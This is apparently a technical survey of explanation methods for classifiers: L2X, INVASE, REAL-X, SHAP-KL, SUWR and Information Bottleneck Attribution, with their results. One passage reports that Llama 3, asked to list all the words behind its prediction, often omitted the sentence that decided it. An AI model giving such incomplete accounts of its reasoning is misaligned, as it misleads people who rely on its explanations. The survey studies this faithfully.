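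EVAL-X uses one network to approximate the true probabilities for every subset of features. To check the approximation, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of the eleven features in their artificial tasks. EVAL-X scored the selections slightly lower than the separate networks did, by at most 0.027 in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The methods ranked the same either way, except that L2X and INVASE swapped places on one task.

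EVAL-X is harder to apply to images. During training, it keeps each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, which leaves about 392 and practically never fewer than 300. It therefore never trains on an input as sparse as a single pixel, and its 11.4% accuracy for L2X is an extrapolation. Still, no predictor could get near 96% from one pixel without using the selector's choice of pixel as a clue.

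### Results with REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X to separate the effect of the random masks from that of the REBAR gradients. It uses the same gradients and penalty per selected feature as REAL-X but trains its predictor jointly with the selector. The table shows how often each method kept the switch feature in the three artificial tasks that have one, what share of its selected features were irrelevant, and its accuracy on handwritten digits.

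| Method | Switch feature kept | Irrelevant share of selection | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24–62% | 19–22% | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 38–47% | 1–3% | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 25–35% | 1–2% | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 3–11% | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The lemma predicts that jointly trained methods never keep the switch, but INVASE and L2X sometimes did. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a k large enough to include the switch. BASE-X kept the switch no more often than INVASE did, so REAL-X kept it because of the random masks.

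In exchange, REAL-X selects more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X, up to 10.7% of its selection. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to its predictor having to do well on random selections. The penalty per feature, γ, may also play a part. They tuned γ separately for each method to get the highest accuracy, and the value for REAL-X was between a quarter and a half of the value for INVASE, so extra features were penalized less. On the artificial tasks, REAL-X's accuracy under EVAL-X was at most 1.1 percentage points above that of the next best method. Overall accuracy can therefore barely drop when a method leaves out the feature that determines which other features matter.

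On the digits, REAL-X selected pixels along the stroke or in places that distinguish one digit from another, while BASE-X marked 1s and 7s with a few pixels or none. REAL-X scored by far the highest under EVAL-X, but still seven points below the accuracy of REAL-X's own predictor. EVAL-X and that predictor are trained in the same way, so the gap probably arises because the selector learned to exploit the errors of the particular predictor it trained against.

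Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The features were square blocks of pixels. A classifier given the whole image was 78.0% accurate, and every selector method reached at least 73% with its own predictor. When EVAL-X scored the selections instead, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, while INVASE reached 52.3% and BASE-X 51.7%, all close to chance. REAL-X had the highest accuracy under EVAL-X, and its selections followed the edges of the heart.

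Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected blocks were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They saw the selections in random order and could give ties. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections contain what a doctor needs. But the methods learned from the true labels, so the ranking is not evidence about a particular classifier. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that this evaluation is more about justifying the label than explaining a model.

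### What random masks leave open

The selector in REAL-X still reads the whole input, so it can choose features whose values happen to favour the right answer. In the switch example, with a penalty of γ bits per selected feature, showing the switch X1 and the feature it points to scores 1 − 2γ, while showing a single feature without X1 scores 0.585 − γ. The selector therefore does best by showing the switch only when γ is below 0.415 bits. Between 0.415 and 0.585 it does best by hiding the switch, and above 0.585 by showing nothing.

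Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, tested this by running REAL-X with room for one feature. They put four patches in each image. One showed a colour that determined which of two animal photographs set the label, and REAL-X could keep one patch. In every image it kept the photograph that counted and left out the colour. On artificial data with a switch, it did the equivalent for at least 80% of the inputs. (They also prove that EVAL-X can rank such an explanation above an honest one, which a later section takes up.)

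They describe a similar problem in text. One invented example is the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." Among reviews of this kind, those with "terrible" as the fourth word are negative more often than those with "not great". A selector can detect "not great", predict that the review is negative, and then show "terrible", although that word describes the day. Someone who sees only "terrible" will correctly guess that the reviewer disliked the movie, but for the wrong reason.

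Hsia and colleagues found two simple schemes that encode the label and still get optimal EVAL-X scores, which Jethani and colleagues reported as accuracy and area under the ROC curve. The switch example helps explain how this is possible. When the selector shows X2 or X3 and hides X1, an ideal EVAL-X predicts the value it sees with 75% confidence and is always right, so its accuracy is 100%, the same as for the honest pairs. Only the log-probability score is worse, at 0.585 bits against 1. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible log-probability score never encodes, but a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable.

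### Attributions for one class

Methods that train no selector can also make an answer look more certain than it is. Many popular attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, explain one class at a time, so the same photograph gets one heatmap for "dog" and another for "cat". Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these methods class-dependent. If a user asks for the explanation of the true label and looks only at the top-scoring features, the method has already removed the features that are evidence against that label, a problem they call label leakage.

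One of their examples is a hospital discharge note that contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain" (the patient reports none). Suppose the whole note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return within a month. An explanation for "will return" can drop the word "denies", which raises the chance implied by the remaining text to 80%.

They prove that a class-dependent method given the true label can select features that predict the label better on average than the complete input does, and that a method that does not depend on the label cannot. They also prove that if the class-dependent method explains the model's predicted class instead, this average gain disappears, but for some inputs the selected features still make the predicted class look more likely than the complete input does.

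Their reply is to compare whole distributions over the classes. They value a set of features by the negative of the KL divergence that INVASE minimises:

v(S) = −KL( P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|x_S) )

The highest possible value is zero. For the discharge note, removing "denies" gives a value of −0.229 bits, because it raises the probability of "will return" from 55% to 80%. A method that only rewards a higher probability of "will return" would score this change as an improvement.

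SHAP-KL uses this value to score single features with Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among the participants. A feature's score is the average amount by which it raises v(S) when it joins subsets of the other features, with every subset size counting equally. For the switch input X1 = 0, X2 = 1, X3 = 0, the scores are 0.57 bits for the switch X1, 0.86 for X2 and −0.43 for X3. They add up to the 1 bit that the whole input provides. X3 scores below zero because its value is evidence for the wrong output. With many features, there are too many subsets to calculate the scores exactly, so SHAP-KL estimates them from a sample of subsets. A variant called FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output the scores directly.

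Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested ten explanation methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. They gave a predictor, trained on randomly masked inputs, a growing share of each input, starting with the top-scoring features, and recorded the average log-probability it assigned to the true label. When the explanations were for the true label, many class-dependent methods scored higher with part of the input than with all of it, but SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally did not.

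A predictor that works better on small subsets could also produce such an excess. Methods that don't use the label cannot leak it on average, so the small excess they showed in two cases must come from the predictor's error. The class-dependent methods showed a larger excess, which suggests that leakage is its main cause.

When the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class instead, no method was clearly best. REAL-X scored highest on the heart recordings, with Grad-CAM close behind. FastSHAP-KL was best on the retinal photographs, where REAL-X came second to last. On the discharge notes, LIME and a SHAP variant scored slightly higher than SHAP-KL, but within the margin of error, and REAL-X failed to train with any of the five penalty strengths tested.

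SHAP-KL does not solve the steering problem for users who look only at the top feature. In the switch example, the top feature is always the one the switch points to, which is X2 when X1 is 0 and X3 when X1 is 1. No single ranking can fix this in general, because the best pair of features may leave out the best single one. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath also defend class-dependent explanations for questions about one fixed class, such as which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing.

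### A definition of leakage

The selector that hides the switch and the explanation that drops "denies" have something in common. In both, the selection depends on information that the user does not see. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, make this precise with two definitions. A selector has no label leakage if

P(Y | x_S) = P(Y | x_S, the selector chose S)

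for every selection it can make. Once a user has seen the values, learning that the selector chose these features must not change the probabilities of the output. A selector has no feature leakage if the same holds for the values of the hidden features. Puli and colleagues define encoding by essentially the same condition as label leakage.

In the switch example, a user who sees only that X2 is 1 assigns a probability of 0.75 to the output being 1. If the user also knows that the selector shows X2 only when X1 is 0, the probability becomes 1. This is label leakage, and it is also feature leakage because the choice reveals the value of X1. When the selector shows X1 and X2 together, its choice adds no information beyond their values.

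Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Two inputs that agree on the selected features but have different probabilities of selecting them are therefore enough to show a leak.

This condition is strict. Even a selector that keeps every word in a review that appears on a fixed list of emotional words leaks, because its choice reveals that none of the hidden words is on the list. If a hidden word changed to a word from the list, such as "awful", the selection would change too.

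Telling a model in writing to list all the words it used does not guarantee the condition either. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews that describe a day and a movie with one adjective each. Some of the reviews end with a request to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model to predict the verdict on the movie and to list all the words it based its prediction on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

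### Selecting without leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues built a selector, SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), that meets their condition by construction. It starts with every feature hidden and repeats two steps. First, a network computes the probability of stopping, using only the visible values. If the process continues, the network uses the same values to choose which features to uncover next. Uncovered features stay visible. Because no decision depends on hidden values, the final selection cannot carry information about them.

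On the switch example, an ideal SUWR reveals X1, then X2 or X3 depending on the value of X1, and then stops. The two features provide the full bit of information, and the order in which SUWR reveals them is also an explanation.

SUWR sees no features when it makes its first choice, so that choice must be the same for every input or random with the same probabilities. In a photograph, for example, the first patch cannot depend on where the object is. If SUWR could show only one feature of the switch model, it could do no better than a fixed choice of X2 or X3, which gives 0.189 bits. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that when every combination of feature values is possible, no leak-free selector that shows exactly one feature can base its choice on the input. They conjecture, but have not proved, that SUWR can represent every leak-free selector under the same condition.

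Their main experiment measures how much other methods gain from leakage. The inputs were all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features, and the output was a known formula. The problem was small enough that they could use linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to closely approximate the best accuracy any leak-free selector can reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tables that selects features while it predicts, all exceeded this limit, so they must leak. TabNet predicted the output perfectly from two features, although the formula depends on all ten. SUWR stayed just within the limit.

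That test had no separate training and test data, so it rewarded leakage. On the artificial tasks with eleven features, Oosterhuis and colleagues tested on new inputs, and leakage no longer helped. They suggest this is because a leaking method has more ways to memorise its training data. The table below gives the results for one of the three tasks with a switch, which has the same formulas as a task that Jethani and colleagues used. The last column is the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.818 for a predictor that received exactly the relevant features.

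| Method | Switch feature kept | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selection | Prediction quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 57% | 79% | 35% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10% | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 92% | 30% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 42% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98% | 20% | 0.810 |

REAL-X again always kept the switch, but 42% of its selected features were irrelevant, four times the share Jethani and colleagues measured on this task with a different training set-up.

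Oosterhuis and colleagues also compared SUWR with REAL-X on images of digits and clothing. SUWR was more accurate at every number of features tested, and REAL-X did worse than a method that selects the same pixels for every image. On digits, this fixed selection nearly matched SUWR once it had more than 30 pixels, so adapting the selection to each image added little accuracy beyond that point. On clothing, SUWR recognised a pair of trousers from two nine-pixel patches, and a bag from four patches, one of which was empty.

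Each step of SUWR requires another run of the selecting network, which takes a lot of computation for large inputs. Oosterhuis and colleagues used patches instead of single pixels for the clothing images, partly to reduce the number of steps. The guarantee covers only SUWR's own predictions. If SUWR learned to copy another classifier, its selections would show which features are enough to predict that classifier's output, but the classifier itself might rely on others.

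## Measuring the information a network uses, in bits, by adding noise

Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), the method behind the monkey heatmap, penalizes each bit of information instead of each feature. Schulz and colleagues take a trained classifier and, keeping its parameters fixed, mix noise into one of its internal layers. They look for the noisiest version of that layer from which the classifier can still produce the label. The places that must stay clear show which parts of the image matter, and the amount of noise at each place determines its score in bits.

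### Replacing a layer's values with noise

An image classifier passes a photograph through a series of layers, and the output R of one such layer is a large grid of numbers. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 50 layers, the layer that Schulz and colleagues chose has 28 × 28 positions, laid out like the photograph, with 512 numbers at each position. Each of these numbers is a unit. IBA replaces the value of every unit with a mixture:

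Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Each unit has its own noise mask λ, between 0 and 1. The noise ε is drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same mean μ and variance σ² as the unit's values across many photographs. At λ = 1 the unit's value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive only ε, a typical value for that unit that doesn't depend on the current photograph.

The noise has to resemble the unit's usual values because the later layers learned from those, and a very unusual input could disturb them for reasons unrelated to the missing information. The mixture matches the usual distribution exactly only when λ is 0 or 1. Mixing independent values from two bell curves narrows the spread, so at λ = 0.5 the mixture has only half the unit's usual variance. Schulz and colleagues note that the mean can also shift when λ depends on the photograph, as it does in their method.

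The best mask maximises I(Z;Y) − β I(R;Z). For the relevance term, I(Z;Y), IBA uses the same kind of lower bound as the selector methods, with the remaining layers of the original classifier as the predictor. These layers are not retrained, so they can't learn to decode the label from the mask. The compression term, I(R;Z), needs an upper bound.

### An upper bound on the compression term

The information that Z keeps about R is an average KL divergence:

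I(R;Z) = E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) ) ]

P(Z|R) is the distribution of the noisy layer's output for one photograph. For a unit with value r, it is a normal distribution with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. P(Z) is the distribution of the noisy layer's output over all photographs, and calculating it would require integrating over every output the layer could have.

Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution Q(Z), in which every unit is independent and follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Writing P(Z|R)/P(Z) as P(Z|R)/Q(Z) × Q(Z)/P(Z) gives

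I(R;Z) = E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ] − KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) )

The last term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and leaving it out cannot make the total smaller. The first term is therefore an upper bound on the information, and IBA penalises this bound.

### The price of one unit

Both distributions in the bound are bell curves and the noise is independent for each unit, so the bound is a sum of one simple formula per unit. In nats, a unit with value r costs

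−ln(1 − λ) + ½ [ (1 − λ)² + λ²(r − μ)²/σ² − 1 ]

The price rises as the noise shrinks, and it rises faster for a unit whose value is unusual. The table converts it to bits.

| λ | r at its mean | r one standard deviation away | r three standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |
| 0.993 | 6.50 | 7.21 | 12.91 |
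| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The column for one standard deviation also gives the average number of bits over all photographs, because the average of (r − μ)²/σ² is 1. The last row is infinite because a continuous value without noise carries unlimited information, as explained in an earlier section.

If a unit's values follow a normal distribution, the true information is ½ log₂(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²) bits. At λ = 0.5, this is 0.5 bits, while the bound is 0.64 bits. The bound is higher because the variance of Z is half the variance of Q.

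IBA starts with λ at about 0.993 for every unit, so almost all of the signal passes. The bound is then 7.2 bits per unit on average, or about 2.9 million bits for the layer's 28 × 28 × 512 = 401,408 units. A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most 10 bits, and the input photograph, with 224 × 224 pixels, three colours and 8 bits per colour, takes up only 1.2 million bits. The layer is a function of the photograph and can't contain more information than the photograph does, so the bound at this point is at least 2.4 times too high.

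These totals explain why Schulz and colleagues use such a small β. With β = 1, replacing the whole layer with noise would reduce the information term by about 2 million nats, while the loss from guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes is only 6.9 nats, so the best mask would be pure noise. They therefore divide β by the number of units, k, and prefer a value of 10/k, or about 0.000025. At that value, a drop of 1 nat in the classification loss offsets about 40,000 nats of information through the bottleneck.

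In theory, the bottleneck shouldn't need so many bits for any β between 0 and 1, because a copy of the label would be enough. But this bottleneck can only weaken the signals of existing units, not compute a new summary, and the evidence for the label is spread over many units. Because of this restriction, the result can be used as a heatmap.

### Fitting a mask to one photograph

Before explaining anything, the method runs the classifier on a sample of photographs to estimate each unit's mean and variance. The documentation for IBA, the software library that accompanies the method, recommends about 10,000. For each photograph to be explained, the steps are:

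1. Give each unit a parameter α = 5 and set λ = sigmoid(α), an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This gives the starting value of 0.993.
2. Blur the mask slightly, so that neighbouring positions get similar values.
3. Make ten copies of the layer's output for this photograph, mix different noise into each, and run the rest of the classifier on them.
4. Add the classification loss for the chosen label to β times the information bound. Change α by one step of Adam, a common version of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1.
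5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten steps.
6. Calculate the price of every unit, add up the 512 prices at each position, and stretch the 28 × 28 map to the size of the photograph.

The learning rate is far higher than is usual for training a network. Adam moves a parameter by very roughly the learning rate at each step, so ten steps can take α from 5 to about −5 and λ from 0.993 to 0.007, which shuts the unit almost completely. Each heatmap requires 100 noisy runs. Schulz and colleagues compare this amount of computation to that of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

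The mask is blurred during fitting because some layers skip positions of their input. Without the blur, the mask learned to pass information only at the positions that later layers use, and the heatmap showed a grid. Blurring only the finished heatmap would hide the grid, but blurring during fitting also averages the gradients of neighbouring positions.

Choosing a layer for the noise is a compromise. Later layers have fewer positions, so stretching their map gives a blurrier heatmap, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) finds that Q is most accurate at the deepest hidden layer.

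### Training a network to predict the mask

Schulz and colleagues also tried a second version, the Readout Bottleneck, which trains one network to produce masks for all photographs. The classifier first processes a photograph without noise. The mask network takes the outputs of several layers, stretched to the same size, and predicts λ for every unit. The classifier then runs again with noise mixed in according to that mask. The loss is the same as before, averaged over the ImageNet training set, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

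Once trained, this version needs no optimisation for a new photograph. Unlike the fitted masks, it also does not use the label of the photograph it explains. The following results are for ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.0% without a bottleneck.

| β | Information per unit, fitted masks | Accuracy, fitted masks | Information per unit, predicted masks | Accuracy, predicted masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
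| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100% | 1.822 | 76.1% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

With fitted masks, the classifier gets nearly every photograph right, including most of the 24% it normally gets wrong. Schulz and colleagues interpret this as the masks removing evidence against the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath described the same effect, label leakage, in other methods that explain one class at a time.

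If the classifier got a photograph wrong, a heatmap fitted to the true label shows evidence that could have led to the right answer. To explain the mistake, we need to fit the mask to the class the classifier predicted, although that heatmap can still make the classifier look more certain than it was. The predicted masks raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points, as we would expect from a method that doesn't know the label.

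### Results on ResNet-50 and VGG-16

Schulz and colleagues compared both versions with ten other methods, using two main scores. For the degradation score, they replaced tiles of the image with a constant value, once from the most important tile to the least and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the class's probability. The bounding-box score is the share of the n highest-scored pixels that fall inside a rectangle drawn around the object, where n is the number of pixels in the rectangle. Higher is better for both.

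| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | ResNet-50, boxes | VGG-16, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, fitted, β = 1/k | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.566 |
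| IBA, fitted, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, predicted, β = 10/k | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

Fitted masks had the best score in five of the six settings. On ResNet-50 with 14×14 tiles, they scored 0.573 and Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.577. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient. Predicted masks did worse than fitted ones in every setting, and Schulz and colleagues recommend the fitted masks.

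The degradation results are weaker evidence for IBA than they look. Where IBA beats Guided Grad-CAM, its lead is between 0.008 and 0.027. Schulz and colleagues also chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score, but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors had suggested. That difference in tuning could easily account for a lead of 0.01.

The lead on the bounding-box test is much larger, at 0.152 over the next best method on both networks, and the settings were not tuned for this test. It used 11,849 photographs in which the box covers less than a third of the image. But the boxes show where people see the object, so if a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap would score badly.

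Two further tests check whether the heatmaps depend on the classifier. In one, Schulz and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random ones, starting from the last layer. Replacing the last layer alone lowered the similarity between the old and new heatmaps by about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. The heatmaps of guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two methods with modified gradient rules, hardly changed even when much of the network was random, so they can't explain what it learned. In the other test, IBA's scores predicted the effect of hiding random sets of tiles better than any other method's scores when the tiles covered more than about 2% of the pixels.

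None of these tests has a known right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test that does in *AttributionLab*, by setting the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. The network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and reports the most common colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally. IBA passed their test for finding the pixels that support the answer. It was the most faithful of the three methods they tested that produce smooth heatmaps and show only supporting evidence. Zhang and colleagues stress that a method that passes could still fail on another network.

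IBA can't show which pixels count against the label. Its scores are KL divergences, which are never negative, and its mask replaces opposing evidence with noise because this raises the label's predicted probability. Opposing evidence therefore scores close to zero, as irrelevant background does.

### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues claim to guarantee that regions scored close to zero are not necessary for the classifier's decision. A unit's score is zero only when λ is zero, which means the later layers received nothing but noise from that unit. If the classifier still produced the label, it didn't need the unit's real value. This holds for the single photograph being explained and doesn't depend on Q being accurate.

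Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that, without noise, the classifier might still use a region that isn't necessary for its prediction. In the film review, a mask could give "wonderful" zero bits because "superb" is enough for a positive label, even if the classifier normally relies on both. The guarantee also applies to one mask as a whole. If another run gives "superb" zero bits and keeps "wonderful", each word is unnecessary when the other is kept, but we can't conclude that the classifier could do without both.

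The guarantee is also about units in a hidden layer, while the heatmap covers pixels. In VGG-16, each unit in the layer that Schulz and colleagues chose depends on a window of 60 × 60 pixels, and neighbouring positions are only 8 pixels apart. A pixel on the tree can therefore influence dozens of positions. The position directly above it may score zero while others with higher scores still carry information about that pixel. Painting over the tree might therefore change the label, even though the classifier can do without the noisy units.

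In practice, scores get close to zero but don't reach it. If α ends at −5, the formula still gives each unit about 0.0001 bits, which adds up to 39 bits over the whole layer, more than is needed to specify a label. The classifier probably can't use evidence spread so thinly among so much noise, but the strict guarantee applies only at exactly zero.

### One photograph and the average

IBA's upper bound holds for I(R;Z), an average over photographs, but each heatmap shows the KL divergence computed for a single photograph. That value can be lower than the information the photograph contributes to the average.

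If a unit's values follow a normal distribution and λ = 0.5 for every photograph, we can calculate the true distribution of Z. For a photograph in which the unit is at its mean, the true contribution to the mutual information, KL(P(Z|r) ‖ P(Z)), is 0.14 bits, while IBA's estimate is 0.46 bits. If the unit is three standard deviations from its mean, the true contribution is 3.39 bits, but IBA's estimate is only 2.08 bits. IBA underestimates the contribution whenever the unit is more than 1.33 standard deviations from its mean, which is the case for about 18% of photographs. Its average over all photographs is still an overestimate, as expected from the derivation.

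This affects the units we expect to matter most, because a unit that responds strongly to monkeys is far from its mean when there is a monkey. A score of 3 bits per pixel on a monkey's face is therefore one term in an average that is an upper limit, and is not itself an upper limit on the information in that face.

### How absolute the bits are

Schulz and colleagues argue that scores in bits have an absolute frame of reference, so we can compare them between regions, inputs and models. Comparisons within one heatmap are the safest, because β is the same for every region. The scores depend on several choices.

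The measured information depends partly on β. For ResNet-50, raising β from 1/k to 10/k cuts the information per unit by 60%, from 0.248 to 0.098, while the accuracy and the degradation score hardly change. The two settings identify much the same important regions but give different bit counts for them. At 1000/k the bottleneck discards all the information, and the heatmap is uniform.

Because of the scaling by k, the penalty per bit also depends on the size of the layer. If one model has twice as many units as another at the chosen layer, its penalty per bit is half as large, so more bits will get through. A difference in bits between two models may therefore come from their layer sizes.

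The independence assumption also inflates the numbers. Suppose all 512 units at one position are copies of each other, and each has λ = 0.5 with its own noise. The 512 noisy copies contain 4.5 bits of information, but the bound adds up a separate estimate for each unit and gives 327 bits. Real units are not exact copies, but they do overlap, so layers with more overlap will score higher for the same information.

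Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption generally fails, but point out that the resulting error can only overestimate the information. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), which applies the method to language models, makes the same point and calls the upper bound a desired property, since the true information should be small. Because the measure is an upper bound, a region with almost no bits contributes almost nothing on average, but a region measured at 3 bits does not necessarily have three times as much information as one measured at 1 bit.

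Even after the fit, the total information is much larger than the label requires, which is at most 10 bits. At β = 10/k, the 0.098 per unit adds up to about 39,000 over the layer. Schulz and colleagues don't state whether their table is in bits or nats. The table also gives 2.5 per unit for the starting mask, where the formula gives 5.0 nats, or 7.2 bits. The difference may come from units that are zero for nearly every photograph, which the library can identify as inactive, but the published description doesn't confirm this.

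Later work suggests that β can also matter for the quality of the heatmaps. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) found that M2IB, a related method for models that match images with text, was highly sensitive to β, with scores that got worse as β grew. *TIB* (2026) describes how to avoid choosing β by moving λ gradually from 0 to 1 and adding up the attribution along the way.

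### Redundant evidence

Schulz and colleagues warn that the fitted mask may discard some of the evidence for a label. For example, if a photograph contains several monkeys, one may be enough for the label, so the mask may leave out the others. They also note that heatmaps can vary slightly between runs because the noise is random.

When two units hold the same evidence, the mask may keep both or close one, depending on how the later layers combine them. If the later layers add the two values, setting both units to λ = 0.5 passes as much signal as one fully open unit and lets through 1.28 bits in total on average, while opening just one to λ = 0.993 lets through 7.2. The mask keeps both because that takes fewer bits, and both units get a score. If the later layers instead take the larger value, and one unit at λ = 0.75 is clear enough, then keeping one lets through 1.73 bits and keeping both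 lets through 3.46. The mask closes one, and the heatmap shows half of the evidence.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) tested this on a trained network in *Do Explanations Explain?*. Starting from random noise, they optimised two patches so that either one alone gave the same output as both together. A fair explanation should give the two patches equal credit. They also created patches that affect one class but not another. IBA ignored the patches that had no effect and gave different heatmaps for different classes, though only when the bottleneck was at the final layer. With redundant patches, it missed some of the evidence.

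This can matter for chest X-rays. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, used a data set in which doctors rate the severity of disease in six regions of the lungs from 0 to 3. In one X-ray, IBA explained a prediction of "severity 3" with only two of the regions rated 3 because those were enough for the prediction, but a doctor would want to see all the regions with that rating.

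Their remedy, Inverse IBA, swaps signal and noise, so the classifier receives noise where the mask is open and the real values where it is shut. The method then searches for the smallest set of values whose removal destroys the prediction. If two regions are each enough on their own for the prediction, the method has to remove both, so both appear in the heatmap. On the same X-ray, it marked every region rated 3 and also one rated 1.

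Inverse IBA and IBA were compared by how much their heatmaps overlapped with the regions that doctors had marked, where 1 is a perfect match. With classifiers for three levels of severity, Inverse IBA scored 0.194, 0.245 and 0.243, and IBA scored 0.145, 0.130 and 0.222. On a second data set, which covers eight chest diseases, IBA scored higher, with 0.114 against 0.088 for Inverse IBA. All these overlaps are low, and the second result shows that finding all the evidence doesn't always bring a heatmap closer to a doctor's marks.

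### Medical images

The same chest X-ray study gives some of the best evidence that a noise bottleneck can reveal something a model learned without being told. One network had learned to predict only the total severity of an X-ray, from 0 to 18. To explain it, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues replaced the classification loss with losses suited to predicting a number. The correlation between the heatmaps and the severity of each region was 0.48 and 0.44 for two versions of the loss, and practically zero for random heatmaps. The network had apparently learned where the disease was from the totals alone.

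Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, applied IBA to CT scans of lungs with Covid-19. Their classifier learned only whether a scan came from a patient with the disease, not where the lesions were. Four physicians compared IBA with Grad-CAM on 30 scans, preferred IBA in most cases, and rated most of its heatmaps as satisfactory at finding the lesions. The ratings measure agreement with what physicians see, and the classifier was right only 73.9% of the time, so a heatmap that matches the lesions could still misrepresent how the classifier decided.

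Demir and colleagues report that IBA tends to underestimate the affected area, which they attribute to the penalty on information. Their data set grades severity by the share of the lung affected, with limits at 25%, 50% and 75%, so an explanation that marks only enough of the lung for a diagnosis could place a patient in too mild a category.

The most mixed results come from Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*. Their classifier identifies subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, from images of many white blood cells per patient. They compared IBA with Grad-CAM, LRP and a version of IBA for input pixels. In one test they removed the top-scoring pixels and retrained the classifier, and in the other they added or deleted pixels without retraining. On a data set of 106 patients,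 Grad-CAM was best in both tests. On the other data set, of 81,214 cells, IBA and LRP were best with retraining, and LRP and the input version of IBA were best without retraining.

IBA picked out details in some cells that are hard to see by eye, such as structure inside a cell that looks uniformly dark violet. In the smaller data set, it also often marked the red blood cells around the white cell that the diagnosis depends on. Without a known right answer, we can't tell whether those marks are errors or the classifier used the surrounding cells.

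## Where to put the noise: the input, one layer or many

A noise mask describes only the layer that receives the noise, so the heatmap changes with the layer. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* shows IBA heatmaps of one photograph of a broom at successively earlier layers of VGG-16. At a middle layer, the heatmap attributes some of the information to a trash can. At the first layer, it spreads the information almost evenly over the image, and the broom becomes less distinct.

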